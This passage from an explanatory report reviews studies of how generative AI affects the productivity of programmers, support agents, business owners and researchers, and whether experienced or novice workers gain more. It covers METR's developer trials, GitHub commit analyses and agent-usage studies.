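Tᵢ is the time task i took, AIᵢ equals 1 if the programmer could use AI, Fᵢ is the forecast time without AI, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%. Without adjusting for the forecasts, the difference was 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably slowed these programmers down, though perhaps only a little. That interval does not account for all 246 tasks coming from just 16 people. When Becker and colleagues accounted for this, the interval became somewhat wider, and even a small widening could make it include zero. The result is therefore more secure for these 16 people than for experienced programmers in general.

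Several checks within the trial supported the slowdown. When the effect was estimated separately for each programmer, three quarters were slower with AI. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on screen recordings and 24% based on the times programmers reported. Programmers who used similar editors with and without AI also took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the result. In a sample of recordings, programmers used AI in about 6% of the tasks where it was banned, which would have made the measured slowdown smaller.

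### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Working with AI may also have been easier. One participant said it "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. In the recordings, programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible on screen. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, so they evidently valued something about it.

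The programmers might also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Programmers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

The programmers had some idea of which tasks suited AI, but they greatly overestimated how much time it would save on all of them. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third, and the smaller the saving they forecast, the larger the slowdown.

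### What caused the slowdown?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. One of the five is over-optimism about AI, because programmers who had noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The others are unreliable output, large and complex projects, unwritten knowledge about the code, and the programmers' familiarity with their work. The trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, and Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

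Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One programmer "wasted at least an hour" on AI attempts before solving the problem without them. In the recordings, programmers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking, cleaning up and waiting take about 15 of the 119 minutes, not counting writing prompts.

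A low acceptance rate does not by itself slow people down. The support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study followed only 38% of suggestions and still got more done. But they could judge a suggested reply at a glance, whereas a change to a large program takes much longer to check.

The evidence on project size and unwritten knowledge comes mainly from what programmers said. One reported that during a large code reorganisation, the AI "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another compared it to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the project a change belongs. A third explained that a line had to stay because of an unusual compatibility problem, which the model had no way of detecting. These accounts are plausible, but METR did not run the same trial on small, new projects, so it cannot tell how much of the slowdown came from size or age.

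Familiarity is easier to study because the same people worked on tasks they knew well and others they knew less well. For the later half of the tasks, programmers rated in advance their experience with that type of task, from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5. It also slowed them down more on tasks they could do from memory than on tasks where they expected to look things up.

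Their comments fit these ratings. One programmer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said Cursor had found a function in the project "that I didn't even know existed". But one participant said of a specialised part of the code that they maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

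Becker and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that familiarity made the slowdown worse. But they could not assign familiarity at random, so the unfamiliar tasks may have suited AI for other reasons, such as depending less on the rest of the project.

Lack of practice with the tool does not seem to have been the main cause of the slowdown. AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not. The paper includes an apparent speedup of about 25% for people with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group had only one programmer in it. After publication, a second programmer reported more than 100 hours of experience, and adding that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

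### What the trial can say about experience

METR recruited no novices, so the trial cannot show that novices would have done better. A newcomer to one of these projects might have gained from AI or lost even more time by failing to notice its mistakes.

The 19% slowdown and the 15% gain in customer support come from studies that differ in occupation, tool, year and type of task, so comparing them can't establish that experience explains the difference. Cui and colleagues estimated a gain in pull requests even for Microsoft's longer-serving developers, though that estimate is uncertain.

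The trial does offer some evidence about domain expertise, because it compares more and less familiar tasks done by the same people. The result resembles the finding in customer support that the AI assistant saved agents more time on problems they had rarely seen. If the result is right, a veteran could save time with AI in an unfamiliar part of a project and lose time in the part he or she wrote, so years of service would be a poor guide to who benefits.

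### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when AI agents were spreading among programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they were abandoning the method. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

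| Trial and participants | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the late-2025 results is statistically significant, so on their own they do not establish that AI saved time. There is stronger evidence that the results changed after early 2025. A rough calculation from the intervals, treating the trials as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the early result and that of the returning programmers, and about 0.03 for the new ones. Something had probably changed, and better tools are one possible explanation. But programmers also had more practice with AI, six of the original participants were missing, and the tasks were different.

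METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

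Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. Using AI for everything would reduce the total from ten hours to seven, a saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving, even with random assignment.

This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The early-2025 trial suggests that they can to some extent, since AI slowed them least on tasks where they expected it to help most. An outside analysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also suggests this. TFD estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because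 it made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and programmers were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. That calculation illustrates how much selection could matter, but it does not measure the missing tasks.

Other problems make the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some programmers from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long either task had taken. These timing errors could make AI look either better or worse.

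After talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and there is no good reason to assume it still holds. How much time AI now saves the same kind of programmer is unknown, because those who gain most are the least willing to work without it in a trial.

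### What METR has measured since

A trial can avoid this problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

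All participants did the same task, so they could not withhold tasks that suited AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the 1.8 figure measures progress from one model to the next and cannot be compared with the 19% slowdown. It does show that a result about one generation of tools can quickly go out of date.

Surveys show much larger gains than the trials did. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, with an average of 12 years' programming experience, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

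These two measures can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week. If the display wasn't worth a week's work, the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI, so counting the difference as time saved overstates the gain. METR (2026) makes the same point about savings estimated from records of people's sessions with coding agents, and treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

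Even the lower survey figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the usual optimism, overcorrected for it, or had work that suited AI less. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

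### Does AI shift review work onto experienced programmers?

METR's trials measured the time spent by the person who wrote the code, but not by the colleague who reviewed it. If AI leads people to submit more code, or worse code, some of the extra work may fall on the maintainers who decide what goes into a project, and they are usually its most experienced members.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study used difference-in-differences to compare projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022.

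Across 2,755 projects, the supported languages had about 4% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, programmers also made 2.4% more follow-up changes before a project accepted the code. This extra rework grew to roughly 6% to 10% in the last three months.

Xu and colleagues then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before Copilot. The table shows the estimated changes for each group.

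| Earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +44% | +18% | +1% |
| Second quarter | +12% | +8% | +1% |
| Third quarter | −4% | +4% | −1% |
| Most active quarter | −19% | +7% | +6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, which left the core contributors with more to review and less time to write code. The figures support this only weakly. Reviews by the most active quarter of contributors rose 6.5%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). The rise is also small, since these contributors had been reviewing about 166 pull requests a year and so reviewed roughly ten more. Ten reviews could hardly take enough time to explain the 164 fewer commits that the article calculates they made.

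Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation for much of the fall in commits, because Xu and colleagues grouped people by their earlier commits. It would produce the same steady decline down the commits column. Comparing busy contributors in supported languages with equally busy ones in other languages would remove this effect, but the published equations do not clearly make that comparison. Pull requests from the most active quarter did not fall, so these people may have been making fewer, larger commits. The article also reports that core contributors' commits fell 42.9% relative to everyone else's, but this is an arithmetic error, and the underlying estimate corresponds to about 30%.

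Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot or which code it had written. They also measured experience by recent activity, so a veteran who had contributed little that year would count among the least experienced. The evidence therefore does not fully support the article's title.

The concern has become more serious since 2021, because AI agents can produce whole contributions with little human effort. Xu and colleagues mention that cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones.

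Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide broader evidence, using records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier and later. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. This is better evidence that agents add to review work than anything from the Copilot preview. How much of that work falls on experienced staff depends on who reviews code in each firm.

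## Where have experienced or stronger workers gained more?

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have reported that experienced or stronger workers gain more from generative AI, the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support. The most convincing evidence comes from a randomised trial with small-business owners in Kenya. Most of the other studies concern programmers, and some show only that experienced people do better with AI, not that they gain more from it. Suppose experts finish 90% of their tasks with AI and 85% without it, while beginners finish 50% with it and 20% without it. The beginners then gain 30 percentage points from AI and the experts only 5.

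### Who writes more code with AI?

Daniotti et al. (2026) reported in *Science* that experienced programmers produced more code when they used AI, while less experienced ones showed no measurable gain. They analysed about 31 million commits to open-source Python projects on GitHub, made from 2019 to 2024 by 100,097 developers in the United States and about 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

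A commit does not normally show whether a person or an AI model wrote the code, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell human code from AI code. Their human examples were mostly functions (blocks of code that each do one job) from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To create matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did much the same job, so the classifier had to learn how AI code differs in style.

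The classifier scored an AUC of 0.96 on code it had not seen before, which means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from real conversations with AI models and on code from models released after the data ended.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions by American developers. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and those who had been active there longest used it for 27%.

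Daniotti et al. estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% of functions was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among developers they call "senior-level". They found no statistically significant change for early-career developers.

GitHub does not reliably record a person's rank or tenure with an employer, so "senior-level" here does not refer to a job title. The commits also cover only public Python projects, so the data leave out work on an employer's private code, even when that is most of what a programmer does.

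Experienced developers also became more likely to combine software libraries in new ways. A library is a package of ready-made code for a purpose such as drawing charts or handling a database. At average AI use, developers introduced an estimated 2.7% more new combinations, and again only the experienced group showed a gain. An expert who tries an unfamiliar library is a beginner in that part of the work, so some of the experienced group's gain may have come from tasks they knew little about. That would fit the evidence from METR's early-2025 trial that AI slowed programmers down most on tasks they knew well.

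Daniotti et al. suggest instead that experienced developers gain more because they understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. This is plausible, but commits do not record how people check code. They cite earlier research in support, but it found that AI let senior developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding, which is a different explanation.

### Two versions of the same study

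Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* with different figures. Journalists and other researchers may quote either version.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | About 31 million |
| AI-written functions, United States, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| AI-written functions, newest GitHub users | 41% | 37% |
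| AI-written functions, longest-active users | 28% | 27% |
| Rise in commits at average American use | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The preprint's main results do not separate gains by developers' experience. Its authors remarked that heavier use by newcomers would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior workers. They drew the opposite conclusion in the published article, after splitting the results by experience. The split therefore looks more like a follow-up analysis than a prediction they set out to test, and a second study should confirm the result before anyone relies on the 6.2%.

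### Did AI cause the extra commits?

Comparing developers with their own earlier work does not account for changes in their circumstances. Suppose a developer starts a new project. She uses AI more because it is good at writing new functions, and she commits more often because a new project needs a lot of code. Her AI use and output would rise together even if AI saved her no time, and the extra commits would appear in the regression as an effect of AI. Experienced developers may start new projects more often than beginners do, which would make their gain look larger.

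In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects". They did run a check on data from before AI coding tools existed, when any function the classifier labelled as AI-written was a false alarm. The share of false alarms did not predict how much a developer produced, so the classifier was not simply picking up a style of code that people write in busy periods. But this check cannot detect the new-project problem, because a new project could not have led anyone to use AI in those years.

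Errors in the classifier probably make the average effect look too small. When researchers measure a cause with random error, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero, roughly as follows:

estimated effect ≈ true effect × V / (V + E)

If measurement error causes as much variation in a developer's recorded AI use as real changes from quarter to quarter do, the estimated effect is half the true effect. Daniotti et al. found that correcting for this error raised their estimates substantially. Even so, their estimated gain of 3.6% is lower than the 6.0% to 15.7% that they calculate earlier experiments would imply at the same level of AI use.

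The same kind of error could produce a false gap between experienced and less experienced developers. Ten functions in a quarter give a much rougher measure of a developer's AI use than two hundred. If early-career developers write fewer functions, the error is larger for them, and their estimated gain will be closer to zero even if their true gain is the same. The article's main text does not compare the size of the errors in the two groups.

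It also reports no test of the difference between the two gains, so, as with the Copilot trials, the results do not establish that the groups differ. Wachs, one of the researchers, says in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) that "the gap is widening, not closing", which is more than these results can support.

Commit counts may also not capture what beginners gain. A student who uses AI to finish an exercise in one hour instead of three saves two hours but makes about the same number of commits. Other data on programmers' output do not clearly show larger gains for experienced programmers either, since Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers.

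### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT?

A sudden loss of access avoids one of these problems, because programmers do not choose when it happens. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky used the announcement for a difference-in-differences study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, comparing daily output in Italy with that in other European countries.

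In the short term, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code after they lost access to ChatGPT. Experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. If losing access had the opposite effect to having it, ChatGPT was helping experienced programmers with routine work and making less experienced ones less productive.

New projects are unlikely to explain this result, because thousands of Italians would have had to start or finish one in the same week. But the evidence is indirect. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see who had been using ChatGPT, and some Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. They also measured experience only by account age.

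The ban also came when ChatGPT was only four months old and many people were still learning what it could do. Beginners may have been spending working hours experimenting with it, in which case a short ban would have raised their output by sending them back to their usual methods. Their output might have recovered without a ban once they had learned to use the chatbot. An experienced user who had just built a daily routine around ChatGPT would lose time during the ban, but that loss reflects the disruption as well as the value of the tool. Because the result comes from a short interruption to an early chatbot, it would be unwise to apply it to the AI agents of 2026.

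### Do experienced people get more from AI agents?

Experience may matter more with AI agents than with suggestion tools, because an agent's user has to define a whole task, describe it clearly and judge a much larger result.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the coding agent that Cursor released in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the study, which covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. To estimate the effect on output, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became the default way to generate code, the organisations with access merged 39% more code changes a week into the main versions of their programs than they otherwise would have. The share of code that developers later reversed did not change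 significantly over the following six months.

A gain of 39% is large, but eight organisations make a small comparison group, and they were not chosen at random. A slow few months at two or three of them could change the estimate a lot. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, cautioned that "there isn't yet a single definitive metric" for AI's economic effect on software engineering.

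The 39% is a figure for whole organisations, so it could have come from experienced developers, beginners or both. The evidence about experience comes from a separate measure, how often people accepted the agent's code.

Developers with more years of work experience accepted the code more often. An extra 6.6 years, one standard deviation, was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate (for example, about 53 of every 100 changes instead of 50). The pattern remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority, so higher rank alone did not explain it. With autocompletion, less experienced developers accepted more.

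For each extra 6.6 years of experience, developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before asking for code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Those who planned first accepted more of the agent's work, probably because they gave clearer instructions and so received code closer to what they wanted, although they may also have chosen different tasks.

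### Why acceptance is not output

A higher acceptance rate can mean that the agent wrote better code for that person, or that the person gave it easier tasks or checked its work less carefully. Designers in the same study accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. This probably doesn't mean that designers are better at directing a coding agent, since they may have asked for simpler things or been less able to see what was wrong.

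Even if experienced developers accept more of the agent's code because it is better, the acceptance rate does not measure how much time they saved. A developer who could have written a change in five minutes saves little time by accepting it. A beginner who would have needed a day saves far more, even after rejecting the agent's first three attempts. In the customer-support study, the strongest support workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although it hardly raised their output.

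Sarkar's results therefore suggest that experienced developers work somewhat more smoothly with an AI agent, but do not show that they gained more output from it.

Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a second study with Sarkar, which tracked how developers at 500 companies used Cursor's agents from July 2025 to March 2026. Simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Requests about documentation, software architecture and code review each grew by more than half. Experienced developers may have an advantage in such work, but Melas-Kyriazi does not report results by experience.

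### Who succeeds with Claude Code?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at whether people achieved what they set out to do with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

The study measures domain expertise in the task at hand. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each session's transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

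Models also classified each session's outcome from its transcript. A session was a "verified success" if the user appeared to have achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as a matching commit, passed tests or the user's confirmation. It was "in trouble" if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
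|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% (intermediate and above) |
| Session in trouble abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% (all other levels) |

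Anthropic adjusted the success rates by comparing sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, the same subject and a similar estimated value. It did not compare users in software jobs with users in other jobs. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did best, though Anthropic suggests they may be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

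Professional programmers routinely save commits and run tests, which can provide evidence of success, while a novice may get a working script and leave no such evidence. On the looser measure of at least partial success, novices were much closer to everyone else, at 77% compared with 91% to 92%. Some of the twofold gap in verified success may therefore reflect working habits.

Models also inferred both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. If a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, making the user look less expert. A user who happens to pick a task that Claude does well will have fewer misunderstandings and may look more expert. Comparing similar tasks reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

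Anthropic also found that, in typical sessions, one instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command, compared with about 5 for a novice. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9% more actions. That makes the expert's total about 1.4 times the novice's (1.09⁴), down from 2.4 times before adjustment. Most of the raw difference therefore came from what experts and novices were working on, and with which model.

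The main limitation is that everyone in the study used AI. An expert who succeeds with Claude Code might have succeeded without it, only more slowly, while a novice who could not have written the program at all gains a great deal from each success, even if successes are rare. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that knowledge of the subject still helps when the agent writes the code, but they don't establish whether people with that knowledge gain more from the agent than people without it. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, though the finding that novices often fail with it doesn't obviously promote the product.

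*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a registered study that should answer this question more directly. Before the experiment, each participant takes tests or answers questions on six things, including coding knowledge, career experience, skill with AI and general reasoning ability. The researchers will then test whether access to AI raises performance more for people who score higher on each of them. The AI models will also attempt every task alone, which should help separate what a person contributes from what the model could have done without them.

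### Why did stronger business owners gain in Kenya?

The trial in Kenya did have a comparison group without AI. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners and randomly assigned them to get either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. The adviser was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions through WhatsApp. The researchers tracked revenues and profits for five months and reported the results in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

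On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The difference between the two effects was an estimated 0.27 standard deviations.

Regression to the mean does not explain this, because the trial compares weak businesses with other weak businesses and strong with strong.

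Otis and colleagues first thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

Small-shop owners with better judgement could easily gain more from AI advice. The advice might be to cut prices, advertise more and stock a new product, which are all reasonable in general. An owner who knows her customers will see that two of these would lose money and try the third. An owner with less judgement may cut prices, sell about as much as before and earn less. The advice isn't based on observing the shop, and no colleague or test reveals the mistake before she loses money.

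A support agent can often solve a customer's problem by copying a good reply to a specific question, but a shop owner needs to do more than copy general business advice to run a shop well. Because the work differs in this way, the opposite findings on skill in the customer-support study and the Kenyan trial don't contradict each other. The Kenyan trial provides no evidence on tenure because it grouped owners by the earlier performance of their businesses, not by how long they had run them.

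### Do senior researchers gain more than junior ones?

A widely cited study of scientists should no longer count as evidence on this question. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a paper on an AI tool for discovering new materials. It reported that the tool had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a large company and had done little for the weakest third. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation. Articles written before then may cite it as proof that AI favours the strongest workers.

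More recent evidence on economists is mixed. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* describes *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, an October 2026 paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang. Jiang and Wang used the National Bureau of Economic Research's records of working papers and journal articles, signs of AI-assisted writing in the text, and a survey of 227 academic economists.

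A study of economists reported by EconoTimes found only weak evidence that AI had raised the average number of working papers. Where exposure to AI was greater, economists who had no research assistant were closer in output to those who had one, but junior economists were further behind their senior colleagues. EconoTimes does not give the size of these differences, so its account does not show whether they are large enough to matter for anyone's career.

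Junior economists used AI more heavily than senior ones and were more likely to use agents, but Jiang and Wang conclude that senior economists got more out of the tools. Among the programmers on GitHub, too, the group that used AI most was not the one whose output appeared to benefit most. In Jiang and Wang's theoretical model, AI takes over the work of carrying out a project, such as cleaning data, which helps people who have nobody to do it for them. Choosing a good question then becomes more valuable, and senior researchers have had more practice at that.

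The model fits the results, but so do other explanations. Economics papers often take years to go from idea to publication, so work on many of those that appeared soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 must have begun without it. Senior economists also have more unfinished projects and more co-authors, which would let them publish more in a good year even without AI. Exposure to AI is also not the same as using it, and exposure was not randomly assigned.

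ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output* (2026), by contrast, reports larger gains among early-career researchers and those in non-English-speaking countries. It also reports larger gains in technical fields such as economics and psychology than in sociology. It describes academic publishing as a market with high fixed costs, because a researcher must review the literature, prepare data, know the statistical methods and write fluent English before a paper can appear. AI should help most where those requirements are hardest to meet.

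The two accounts disagree about career stage, but they agree that AI can substitute for help a researcher lacks. Junior economists are less likely to have a research assistant. In Jiang and Wang's results, economists without an assistant were catching up, but junior economists were falling behind. Separate comparisons by support and by seniority cannot show which effect is larger for a junior economist without an assistant.

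## What decides who gains?

New support agents gained more from AI than long-serving ones, while in Kenya stronger business owners gained and weaker ones lost. Both patterns can arise because experience has two opposite effects. Experienced workers have less time to save on a job they already do quickly, but they are often better at telling the AI what to do and spotting its mistakes.

### When does AI save time?

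Suppose a task takes a worker h minutes alone. With AI, the worker spends c minutes briefing the tool and checking its output, which is usable with probability p. If the output is unusable, the worker does the task alone after all. The average time with AI is:

c + (1 − p)h

AI therefore saves ph − c minutes on average, so it saves time only if ph is greater than c. The table shows four cases with invented numbers.

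| Task and worker | Time alone (h) | Briefing and checking (c) | Chance of usable output (p) | Average time with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, newcomer | 60 min | 15 min | 0.6 | 39 min | Saves 21 min |
| Short task, veteran | 20 min | 15 min | 0.6 | 23 min | Loses 3 min |
| Large delegated task, veteran | 240 min | 30 min | 0.7 | 102 min | Saves 138 min |
| Large delegated task, newcomer | 400 min | 90 min | 0.2 | 410 min | Loses 10 min |

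On the short task, the AI is equally reliable for both workers. The newcomer saves time because he is slow without it, while the veteran takes almost as long to brief and check the AI as to do the work herself. On the large task, the newcomer again has more time to save, but he describes the job poorly, so he gets usable output only one time in five. He also spends three times as long as the veteran on briefing and checking.

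This newcomer loses more time to bad output than to slow briefing and checking. If he briefed and checked as quickly as the veteran but still got usable output only 20% of the time, he would need 350 minutes and save 50. If he stayed slow but got usable output 70% of the time, as the veteran does, he would need 210 minutes and save 190, which is more than the veteran saves.

Workers can also choose not to use the tool. A veteran who recognises that the short task is a bad use of AI will do it unaided in 20 minutes, so people who judge this well should rarely lose time. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged it. They expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

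The formula holds only if workers notice every bad result. If using AI adds a 5% chance of a hidden mistake that later takes ten hours to fix, it adds an average of 30 minutes per task, more than the newcomer saves on the short task.

This model helps organise the evidence, but it can fit almost any result if we can choose h, c and p freely. A real test would measure all three for the same workers. METR's trial came closest, but all its participants were experts.

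### Room for improvement

The simplest explanation for larger gains among newcomers is that they have more room to improve. This fits the results for support agents and the experiment in Argentina, where AI helped less educated participants most. It also fits comparisons of the same person on different tasks, which are more persuasive because they rule out differences in character or general ability. Support agents saved more time on topics they had rarely handled, and METR's programmers lost less time on unfamiliar work.

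Specialists also have room to improve when they work outside their own field. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises a 2025 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of 776 employees at Procter & Gamble. AI narrowed the gap between technical and commercial specialists, whose ideas for new products became more balanced. These specialists were experienced but lacked expertise in the other group's field.

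The Kenyan trial does not fit this explanation, because the weakest businesses did worse with the AI adviser even though they presumably had the most room to improve. Google's 2024 trial of its internal coding tools does not fit it either. According to Imas, more experienced developers saved more time, possibly because the work required a lot of checking and judgement.

### How hard is the task for the AI?

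In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The researchers rate each task on four things: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much the worker must know about its context. A task that scores high on at least three counts as complex. By this standard, answering a routine billing question is simple and redesigning a large program is complex.

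Most experiments use simple tasks, so most published results will show larger gains for novices even if complex work is common in real jobs. The effect of GPT-4 also depended heavily on the task in the experiment with Boston Consulting Group. It improved the consultants' shoe proposals but led many of them to choose the wrong brand in another task.

But task difficulty can explain why some workers gain more than others only if they do different tasks, or if the AI's success depends on who is using it. In Kenya, strong and weak business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so difficulty alone cannot explain why their gains differed.

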